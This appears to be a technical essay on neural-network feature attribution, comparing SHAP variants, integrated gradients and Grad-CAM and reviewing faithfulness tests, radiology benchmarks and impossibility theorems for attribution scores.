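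Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by drawing absent inputs from their distribution conditional on the known ones, but KernelSHAP ignores the known values when drawing them because that is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue on causal grounds in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this approximation is the right definition. Two properties of an object may be linked in the world, but a program's inputs can be set separately, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. To measure an input's effect on the output, one should therefore draw the absent inputs from their ordinary joint distribution, regardless of the known values. The paper warns against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

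Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in practice. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but conditional absence gave all seven nonzero scores. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model uses a forbidden input. Conditional scores estimated directly from training data are also fragile. Adding a tiny amount of noise makes every measurement unique, so any one value identifies the example, and all the inputs get equal scores whatever the model does.

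"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" recommends Baseline Shapley, which uses a single reference input, as integrated gradients does. We used this method to get 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The paper proves that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms. One of them, demand monotonicity, requires that if raising an input never lowers the output, raising it never lowers that input's score. If proportionality replaces this axiom, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the set.

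A well-chosen reference can make the explanation more useful. For example, if a bank rejects a loan application, a reference with the applicant's own age ensures that age gets none of the credit. But someone has to choose the reference, and *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) reports that the usual choice is zero, which is also the average for standardised data. Baseline Shapley also tests more unusual inputs than integrated gradients. With a black reference image, it replaces some of the photograph's pixels with black ones, while integrated gradients only dims the photograph.

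Kumar and colleagues think that neither the conditional nor the interventional way of treating an input as absent is satisfactory. They acknowledge that one reason to use conditional scores is to detect proxies. If a model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, race can have a nonzero conditional score even though the model doesn't use it directly, while its interventional score is zero. However, computing conditional scores requires modelling how all the inputs are related, and the scores depend on which inputs one includes.

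For example, suppose a model takes two independent fair coins, A and B, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. For the input (1, 1), each coin gets a score of 0.375. Adding an exact copy of B as a third input raises A's score to 0.417 and gives B and its copy 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. A's score rises even though the model behaves as before and A is independent of the copy.

Interventional absence runs the model on inputs that never occur. Suppose a dataset includes two measurements and their product. Varying the product while holding the measurements fixed creates impossible combinations, and the model's outputs for these affect the scores, though it was never trained on them. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 attack that exploited this. Researchers built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on KernelSHAP's unrealistic ones, so the explanations made the models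 look fair.

Interventional absence still seems the better choice for studying a network's internals. A model that outputs x2 instead of x1 gives the same results on all the coin data, so both models get conditional scores of 0.25 and 0.25. The interventional scores are 0.5 and 0 for the x1 model and 0 and 0.5 for the x2 model, which shows which input each model uses. The scores differ only because the calculation includes the unrealistic inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the two models give different outputs.

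*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another option, based on how the features cause one another. If x1 causes x2 in the coin example, setting x2 does not change x1, and the scores are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 changes x1 too, and the scores are 0.25 each. This method is suitable for asking what would happen if somebody changed the real property. But it requires causal knowledge that a researcher may not have, and it gives different explanations of the same model on the same data depending on which feature causes the other.

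### Irrelevant inputs with high scores

Researchers who use logic to explain classifiers raise a more fundamental objection. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a set of inputs sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any input were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. They proved that for any number of inputs above two or three, Shapley values give misleading rankings for some functions, such as placing an irrelevant input above a relevant one.

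*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, x1 and x2, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs −0.5 for (0, 0), 1.5 for (0, 1), and 1 whenever x1 is 1. The input to explain is (1, 1). Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees the output, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. Yet the SHAP value is 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

The average output is 0.75, and learning x1 raises the expectation to 1, a gain of 0.25. But if we already know that x2 is 1, the expectation is 1.25, and learning x1 lowers it to 1. The gain and loss cancel, so x1 scores 0. Conditional and interventional absence give the same result because the inputs are independent. Using (0, 0) as a single reference doesn't help either, since x1 then scores 0.5 and x2 scores 1.

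One possible reply is that sufficiency and Shapley values measure different things. The model uses x2 when x1 is 0, so x2 isn't a dummy, and if we don't know x1, knowing x2 changes what output we should expect. Sufficiency also gives odd results. In the small network, fixing x1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x2 is irrelevant by this definition. But if x1 drops to 0, x2 keeps the output at 0.5, so it isn't obvious that x2 should get no credit.

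The objection applies more strongly to how people read the scores. Many users would take a score of zero to mean that an input contributed nothing, which would be badly wrong in the two-input example. A high score is also easy to misread. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and a person with x = 1. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is 0, so the input scores 2. A user might conclude that raising x would increase the output further, but the output is already at its maximum.

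In a 2020 study, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

The critics have narrowed their claim. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledged the objection that other definitions exist, but replied that its counterexamples were numerous and applied to a well-established definition. By 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues attributed the problem to the usual value function and defended Shapley values themselves.

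*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) had already proposed keeping the Shapley formula and changing v. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes a version in which v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the inputs in S are fixed. In the two-input example, this gives x1 a score of 0.5 and x2 a score of 0. It would also give x2 a score of 0 in the small network if the inputs were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. This change removes the cancellation, but the scores no longer measure how much each input raised or lowered the output.

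The counterexamples show that the axioms don't prevent such rankings, which matters because the axioms are the main argument for using Shapley values. But people constructed these functions to be counterexamples, so we can't infer from them how often trained networks produce such rankings.

### Text and large models

Applying SHAP to a language model requires choosing the players, a way to remove them, and the number to explain. The players can be tokens, words, sentences or whole documents in the prompt. They can also be hidden units or dictionary latents. The number can be the log-probability that the model assigns to a particular answer.

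Neither deleting a word nor replacing it with a filler token is a neutral way to remove it. Deleting "not" usually leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting a verb leaves a fragment unlike most of the training text. A word's score depends on what the model does with such texts, so the dispute about how to represent absence applies here too.

The number of model runs grows quickly with prompt length. For a prompt of 500 tokens, sampling 100 random orders takes about 50,000 runs to explain a single number. Grouping the tokens into 10 paragraphs reduces this to 1,024 runs and gives an exact result. But a group's score may differ from the sum of its members' scores when they are treated separately. In the coin example above, B and its copy get 0.375 as one player, compared with a total of 0.333 as separate players.

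Integrated gradients with 300 steps needs 300 gradient calculations regardless of prompt length, though each takes more compute than an ordinary run of the model. The number of gradient calculations in GradientSHAP doesn't depend on prompt length either. KernelSHAP and order sampling need only the model's outputs, so they also work on a model whose weights are secret, if its owner reveals the relevant probabilities.

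DeepSHAP can be noticeably slower than integrated gradients even on small networks. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained networks with 20 inputs on artificial data and compared several attribution methods with scores derived from the functions that generated the data. An implementation of DeepSHAP took about 33 seconds per dataset, while integrated gradients took about 2. DeepSHAP ranked the inputs more accurately on all three tasks, with rank correlations of 0.64, 0.51 and 0.47, compared with 0.56, 0.40 and 0.43 for integrated gradients. Katakam's own method did better than both and took at most a tenth of a second.

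However, DeepSHAP used 200 training examples as references, while integrated gradients used only the average input. Since the two methods can give identical scores with the same reference, as they do on the small network, some or all of the difference in accuracy may come from the references. Running integrated gradients with the same 200 references would show how much does, but would take up to 200 times as much computation.

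## Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a coarse heatmap of the image regions that raised the score of one class, such as "dog". It does this by combining the activations of a late layer with their gradients and, unlike integrated gradients and SHAP, needs no reference input. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers (*Grad-CAM*, 2016). It requires one forward pass and a partial backward pass, so it takes far less computation than covering parts of the image one at a time and measuring how the score changes.

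### From feature maps to a heatmap

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. A filter gives a high value wherever the image resembles the pattern in its weights, and its values at all positions form a grid called a feature map. A layer with 512 filters produces 512 maps. Later layers apply their filters to the maps of earlier ones, so they respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects. Their maps are usually smaller. In VGG-16, an image classifier, the last convolutional layer produces 14 × 14 maps from a 224 × 224 pixel image. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, although its value depends on a wider area.

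Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because it responds to complex patterns but still retains their locations. When they tried earlier layers, the heatmaps located objects less well.

Let y be the score of the chosen class before the network converts scores to probabilities, and let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map. Grad-CAM first calculates the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every map. It then averages the gradients over the Z cells of each map, which gives each map a single weight:

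αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Next it multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the maps and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Finally, software enlarges this grid to the size of the image by interpolating between cells, and usually rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

Each step of Grad-CAM loses information. The gradient describes only small changes around the actual activations, so saturation is a problem here too. Grad-CAM also gives a score of zero to a unit that affects the output by being off. We can see this in the small network if we treat h1 and h2 as two maps with one cell each. At (1, 0.5, 1), their activations are 0 and 5 and their gradients are −1 and 0. Both products are zero, so the heatmap is blank, even though the output is 1 because h1 is off. Integrated gradients gave h1 a score of 1 because h1 was on at the reference input.

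Adding the maps together hides which pattern raised the score at a given place, and lets patterns with opposite effects cancel. Setting negative totals to zero then removes the places that counted against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this step with a test of how well the heatmaps locate objects in photographs, where the error was 59.65% with the step and 74.98% without it. That result supports dropping negative evidence when locating a dog, but less so when explaining why the network gave "dog" a low score. To explain a low score, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients, which produces a map of the evidence against the class.

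Enlarging the grid makes it look more precise than it is. On a radiograph 2,000 pixels wide, each cell in a grid 14 cells wide spans about 143 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this coarseness is why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles.

A finished Grad-CAM heatmap doesn't show how strongly the network favours the class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The heatmap for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a heatmap can look convincing for a class to which the network gives almost no probability.

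Coarse heatmaps can still help reveal bias in training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%, and the heatmaps highlighted features such as white coats and stethoscopes instead.

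### What averaging hides

The averaging step can erase evidence. Suppose a network has a single 2 × 2 feature map, and its class score is 3 times the top-left cell minus each of the other three cells. The gradients are then 3, −1, −1 and −1. If the top-left cell is 1 and the others are 0, that cell adds 3 to the score. But the gradients average to zero, so the feature map gets a weight of zero and the heatmap is blank.

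Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, remove the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the maps:

HiResCAM = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

where ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. The table compares the two methods on this example and on a second one, before either method removes negative values. The cells run from top left to bottom right.

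| Feature map | Gradients | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3, −1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 3, −1, 0, 0 |

In the second row, Grad-CAM highlights the two top cells equally, although the top-right cell lowered the score.

The averaging makes more sense given Grad-CAM's origin in an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks that average each final map into one number and then apply a single linear layer. In these networks, every cell of a map has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same heatmap there, and before negative values are removed, its cells sum to the class score minus a constant. Draelos and Carin note that ResNets and DenseNets, two common families of image classifiers, are built this way. The averaging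 failure therefore can't occur at their last layer.

HiResCAM's values also sum to the score minus a constant if the network flattens its final maps instead of averaging them, then applies one linear layer. This is no longer guaranteed when several layers follow the maps, as in VGG-16. HiResCAM is then just gradient times activation, and saturation can make its values misleading.

Draelos and Carin trained two networks of the flattened kind on photographs of 20 types of object. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps and, for most types, judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines (31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on the other). HiResCAM is exact for these networks, so Grad-CAM did better on both comparisons despite being the less accurate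 account of the network's calculation.

### Variants

Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted average of only the positive ones. This is meant to help when an image contains several objects of the same class. The first example in the table would no longer be blank, because the negative gradients couldn't cancel the positive one. But each map still gets a single weight, so the second example would still highlight the top-right cell.

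Score-CAM weights feature maps without using gradients. As Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) explain in *Beyond Accuracy*, it enlarges each map, masks the image with it, and runs the network on the masked image. The class score from that run determines the map's weight. This avoids saturated gradients but takes one run per map, and masked images may be unlike anything in the training data. The final weights are always positive, so a map that is evidence against the class still adds to the heatmap, but with a smaller weight.

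Eigen-CAM projects a layer's activations onto their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. It doesn't use gradients or the class score, so its map is the same for every class. The map therefore shows what is prominent in the layer but can't explain a particular prediction.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi tested Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, integrated gradients and SHAP on malaria classifiers, adding noise and blur to images of blood cells. None of the four was robust, and the explanations deteriorated at noise levels where the predictions were still accurate.

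### Comparisons with radiologists

Medical imaging is a demanding test because experts can mark where a disease is visible. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group marked the same images to show how well people agree. The researchers measured how much the heatmaps overlapped with the outlines and how often a heatmap's brightest point fell inside the outline (the hit rate).

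Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap was on average about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, though its overlap was higher than the radiologists' on two of the ten findings. The network distinguished images with and without devices such as tubes and pacemakers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on a device only 36% of the time.

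Saporta and colleagues point out that poor overlap can come from a network that relies on the wrong part of the image, a heatmap method that misrepresents a sound network, or both, and that their test can't distinguish between these causes. Draelos and Carin go further and reject overlap as a test of explanations. They mention a network that detected pneumonia from metal tokens in radiographs. A faithful heatmap for that network would highlight the token and score badly against an outline of the lung.

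A standard DenseNet-121 averages its final maps before a single linear layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging step can't be moving the heatmap off the lesion. However, each cell in those maps draws on a wide area of the image, so information about a lesion may reach the score through a neighbouring cell. The exact sum is over positions in the last layer, which only roughly match positions in the image.

A more direct check is to cover the lesion and run the network again. If the score drops, the network was probably using the lesion and the heatmap missed it, though the drop could also be a reaction to the unnatural patch. An unchanged score is less conclusive, because other evidence in the image may make up for the covered lesion. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar check on 2,510 photographs, covering one patch at a time. The changes in score had a rank correlation of 0.254 with Grad-CAM, compared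 with 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Although Grad-CAM did better, 0.254 is weak agreement for two methods that are supposed to locate the same evidence.

*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used eye tracking to compare heatmaps with where five radiologists looked. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other. Even so, a network may use different evidence than radiologists do.

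Heatmaps that miss some lesions might still be useful if they revealed when a network was wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on radiographs from one American hospital, then tested them on images from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms. For each reported finding, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest.

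At the Vietnamese hospitals, 56.6% of the DenseNet's reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the half the network was most confident in reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting by heatmap was slightly worse than keeping every finding. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector based on confidence did not raise its AUC by more than 0.011 at any site.

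The share of a heatmap that falls on the chest is a crude measure, because a heatmap can lie entirely inside the chest and still miss the lesion. Nearly all the DenseNet's heatmaps favoured the chest, whether the finding was right or wrong. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm also requires strong evidence for the disease, and that this evidence is in the chest too. A heatmap shows where the evidence was, but the network can still misread evidence from the right place.

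### Vision transformers and language models

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a token, so its later layers have no feature maps. An extra class token, which has no position in the image, collects information from the patches through attention, and the network computes its class scores from that token.

To apply Grad-CAM, Chapagai and colleagues arranged the patch tokens back into a grid and treated each dimension of their vectors as a feature map. Their images gave 768 maps on a 20 × 20 grid. They left out the class token and used the vectors that enter the last attention module. The method would fail on later vectors because the class token takes in nothing from the patches after that module, so the patches' gradients are zero. Grad-CAM doesn't need a privileged basis here because each cell's value is the dot product of its vector with the average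 gradient, and rotating the space doesn't change that product.

The results were still poor. For findings that radiologists had also marked, the brightest point fell inside the reference outline 38.1% of the time for the transformer and 57.5% for the DenseNet, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The transformer classified radiographs from the training hospital almost as accurately as the DenseNet (average AUC 0.837 against 0.847). But the transformer's Grad-CAM maps were spread almost evenly over the image, and how much they concentrated on the chest correlated only weakly with the same measure for LIME and SHAP maps, which agreed much better with each other. This suggests that much of the problem comes from applying Grad-CAM to a transformer. Attention has mixed information between patches many times by the last layer, so a token's vector may contain little information about the patch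 it came from.

Selvaraju and colleagues mentioned text only as future work, and no standard version of Grad-CAM for language models has emerged since. One can treat the tokens of a prompt as a grid with a single row, choose a possible next token as the "class", and apply the same formulas. But the prediction depends on the final layer's output only at the last position, so every other token would score zero there. One has to use an earlier layer, and the scores depend on which layer one chooses.

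The averaging step is also harder to justify for text. It assumes that a pattern affects the score in much the same way wherever it appears. That is often reasonable for a dog in a photograph, but swapping the nouns in "the dog bit the man" changes the meaning. Without the averaging, the method is gradient times activation at the chosen layer, which has the same saturation problem. A study that reports Grad-CAM scores for a language model has to state the layer, the target token and whether it averaged the gradients, because the name alone doesn't specify the calculation.

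## Whether attribution scores can be trusted

An attribution is faithful if its scores match what the network does with the input. We can check this for the small network by reading its weights, which show that any score for x3 other than zero would be wrong. Nobody knows the correct scores for a large network, so researchers test for properties they expect a faithful method to have. Each test depends on an assumption about those properties, and a method can pass one test and fail another.

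### Scrambling the weights

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, destroying the learned weights should change it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and comparing each method's heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, then compared the heatmaps with those of networks trained on correct labels.

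Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that doesn't use a trained network.

The result for integrated gradients depended on the method of comparing the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the rank correlation between absolute scores remained high. But the rank correlation between signed scores dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

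The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) explains much of this, since it is zero for every black pixel when the reference is black. Suppose half the pixels in an image are black, and two unrelated networks give random scores to the rest. The rank correlation between their absolute scores is about 0.86, while the correlation between their signed scores is zero on average. The absolute scores correlate because the black pixels score zero for both networks, so a heatmap of absolute scores can look right even for a network that has learned nothing.

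Adebayo and colleagues didn't test SHAP, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested a version based on DeepLIFT and found that it responded to randomisation, as did the other methods that leave gradients unmodified.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is faithful. Plain gradients pass, but at (1, 0.5, 1) they assign zero to both inputs that produced the small network's output. A method that returned random numbers generated from the weights would also pass.

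A method can also fail the sanity check because of the images it is tested on, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed. On artificial images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. In a photograph with a single central object, the network's evidence and the strongest edges may be in the same place, so a map can stay similar when the weights are randomized even if the method does respond to them.

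Similar heatmaps can also come from different calculations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes several attribution methods as distributions over paths from the output back to the input. Under layer-by-layer randomisation, these distributions differed between trained and randomised networks even where the heatmaps looked alike.

### Removing the highest-scoring inputs

To draw a deletion curve, a researcher removes parts of the input, from highest score to lowest, and records the output after each removal. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the highest-scoring parts first, so a large area is better.

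In the small network at (1, 0.5, 1), setting x1, x2 and x3 to zero in that order gives outputs of 0.5, 0 and 0. Removing x3 first, then x1 and x2, gives 1, 0.5 and 0. The deletion test therefore correctly gives a better score to the ranking with x3 last. But it uses only the order, so it can't distinguish the integrated gradients scores of 2/3 and 1/3 for x1 and x2 from the Shapley values of 0.75 and 0.25. The insertion curve is the same whether x2 or x3 comes second, because adding x1 alone already brings the output to 1. If we remove an input by setting it to 1 instead of 0, the output never changes and every ranking gets the same deletion curve.

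The usual objection is that partly deleted images are unlike the training data, so the network's output may change because of the holes rather than the lost evidence. Hooker and colleagues proposed the remove-and-retrain test in 2019 to address this. As Katakam describes it, a researcher replaces the top-ranked inputs with their average values in both the training and test data, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. The new network was trained on such inputs, so their unfamiliarity cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

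However, the test now measures a different network. Suppose one input is an exact copy of another, and the original network uses only one of them. A faithful ranking puts that input first, but after it is removed, the new network can maintain its accuracy by learning to use the copy. In images, the gaps left by removed pixels can also reveal the label. If a method ranks the strokes of a handwritten 7 highest, removing them leaves a gap in the shape of a 7. A drop in accuracy shows that the removed inputs carried information about the label that the new network couldn't get elsewhere, but not that the original network relied on them.

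Katakam ran this test on two real tabular datasets with five attribution methods, and the areas under the accuracy curves differed by less than 0.01 on each. Katakam's own method, which had the best rank correlations in the tests on artificial data, came last on one of the real datasets. LIME, which had the worst rank correlations on two of the three artificial tasks, came first on the other. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features. But redundant inputs could also hide real differences between the methods, and one would need the score of a random ranking to tell.

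Researchers judge attribution methods by insertion and deletion curves, so a method can be trained to optimise those curves directly. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network, attached to a frozen image classifier, to rank pixels. At each training step, they keep a random number of top-ranked pixels, replace the rest with black, blur or noise, and reward the ranking if the classifier still assigns a high probability to its original prediction.

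Averaged over four classifiers, the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve was 0.494 for their method. It was 0.422 for RISE (which measures the effect of random masks), 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.343 for GradientSHAP.

A high score here means that the classifier stays confident when black or blur replaces all but the top-ranked pixels. The score measures how the classifier responds to partial images, and it may rely on other evidence when given the whole photograph. Møller and colleagues also used the same kinds of replacement in training and evaluation. On one classifier, their lead over RISE was 0.199 with black replacement and 0.063 with blur, although the order of the three methods they compared stayed the same. They acknowledge that their ranking network sometimes focuses on the wrong area, because it predicts a ranking for each image without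 testing it on that image.

Using a single ranking also assumes that the best set of n pixels is always part of the best set of n + 1. Møller and colleagues concede that this is arguably unrealistic. Suppose a model outputs 0.6 if x1 is present and 1 if x2 and x3 are both present. The best single input is x1, but the best pair is x2 and x3, so no single ranking gives the best set at both sizes.

### Planting the answer

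Researchers can also test attribution scores on artificial tasks where they know which inputs matter. In Katakam's artificial datasets, 14 or 15 of the 20 inputs had no effect on the label. SHAP gave these inputs between 16% and 50% of the total attribution, depending on the task, and integrated gradients gave them between 25% and 53%.

These figures may not reflect errors by the attribution methods, because Katakam's answer key comes from the function that generated the data, not from the trained network. On the two harder tasks, the networks fitted the training data perfectly, including its random label errors, but were right on only about 85% of new examples. They may have used the irrelevant inputs to memorise those errors. If so, a faithful method should give those inputs credit.

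Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, varied what the network had learned while keeping the test images the same. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, and the last version had no watermark. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUC for telling dogs from cats.

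| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on confounded images did much worse when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, so they had relied on it. The networks trained on balanced images did about equally well in every test. A method that reveals what a network has learned should give the watermark much more importance in the first group of networks than in the second.

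Clark and colleagues tested integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and deconvolution. They ran each method on test images with and without the watermark, took the absolute values of the scores, and divided the average in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever images the network had been trained on. Among the confounded and balanced networks, the presence of the watermark explained 70% of the variation in the ratio for integrated gradients and 68% for GradientSHAP, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal during training explained 2% for each.

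As controls, the researchers calculated the same ratio for an edge detector and for the raw pixel values, neither of which involves a trained network. Both ratios also rose when the watermark was present. They then repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The networks classified about as well as before, but GradientSHAP now gave the pale watermark *less* importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did too, except in the networks trained on images without the watermark. If the reference was all zeros, the usual default, reversing the scale moved the watermark's pixel values closer to the reference, which would explain the change.

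A second study varied the brightness of whole images and got a similar result. Most of the methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training.

The high scores in the networks trained without watermarks are less clearly wrong. The watermark did disturb those networks, since their AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.847 on the confounded test. Clark and colleagues also point out that balanced networks might use the watermark's pixels to cancel its effect on the animal underneath. But it is hard to justify the nearly equal scores of the confounded and balanced networks, because only the confounded ones depended on the watermark to identify the animal.

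The study used one type of convolutional network with default settings and didn't test Grad-CAM. It also discarded the signs of the scores, the part of integrated gradients that responded to scrambled weights, so signed scores might separate the networks better.

### Agreement between methods

Attribution methods often disagree, which limits how useful it is to compare them as a check when the correct attribution is unknown. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, which they called the disagreement problem.

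Disagreement alone doesn't show that a method is wrong. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the credit differently in the small network because they use different rules for inputs whose effects overlap. Nor does agreement show that methods are right. At (1, 0.5, 1), plain gradients, guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks all give x1 and x2 a score of zero. Methods that multiply by the distance from the reference can agree because of that shared step, whatever the network does. Katakam calls agreement a circular measure of quality because it rewards methods for resembling each other.

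We also can't expect scores to agree between equally good networks. If x2 is always a copy of x1, a model that outputs x1 and a model that outputs x2 make identical predictions, but a faithful ranking puts x1 first for the first model and x2 first for the second. Using the same ranking for both models means either being wrong for one of them or leaving the two inputs unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this conflict for strongly correlated inputs.

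### What a score implies about changing an input

People often want to use attributions to predict what will happen if an input changes. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a classifier responds to a label printed on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, proved that integrated gradients and SHAP can't guarantee a better answer than guessing. Their theorem has four premises:

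1. The method is complete.
2. The method is linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score that its own function would give it alone.
3. At least some of the references lie outside the range of changes that the user wants to know about.
4. The model belongs to a class that can combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

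Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two premises. The third is usually true, because an all-zero or black reference is far from most inputs. The fourth holds for ReLU networks of reasonable size, which are piecewise linear. It does not hold for linear models, where the scores show the effect of a change.

The proof relies on the gap between the reference and the input. If a model has a single input, with a reference of 0 and an actual value of 1, completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever values f takes between 0 and 1. The table shows four such models, each made of straight lines between the listed points.

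| Model | f(0) | f(0.75) | f(1) | f(1.25) | Score | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | Output rises |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |

Suppose a user knows that the model is either A or B and sees a score of 1. If the user answers "falls" with probability p, the answer is right with probability p for model B and 1 − p for model A. These add up to 1 for any p, as they would for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can build such a pair for any score and any two behaviours near the input. With several inputs, linearity means that a method can't avoid this result by moving the credit to a different input.

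The theorem therefore invalidates two common inferences. A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the input will increase the output, as model B shows, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the input, as model C shows. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

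Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the theorem's two axioms, but their scores cannot be used to infer how the model behaves near the input. This differs from Sarpong and Commey's description of the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures outside worst cases like networks B and C, which training may rarely produce. In a simple family of models, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of the score does not match the sign of the local slope for at least a quarter of the models under a range of references. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the tests, both at predicting whether to raise or lower an input and at detecting which inputs the output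 was sensitive to.

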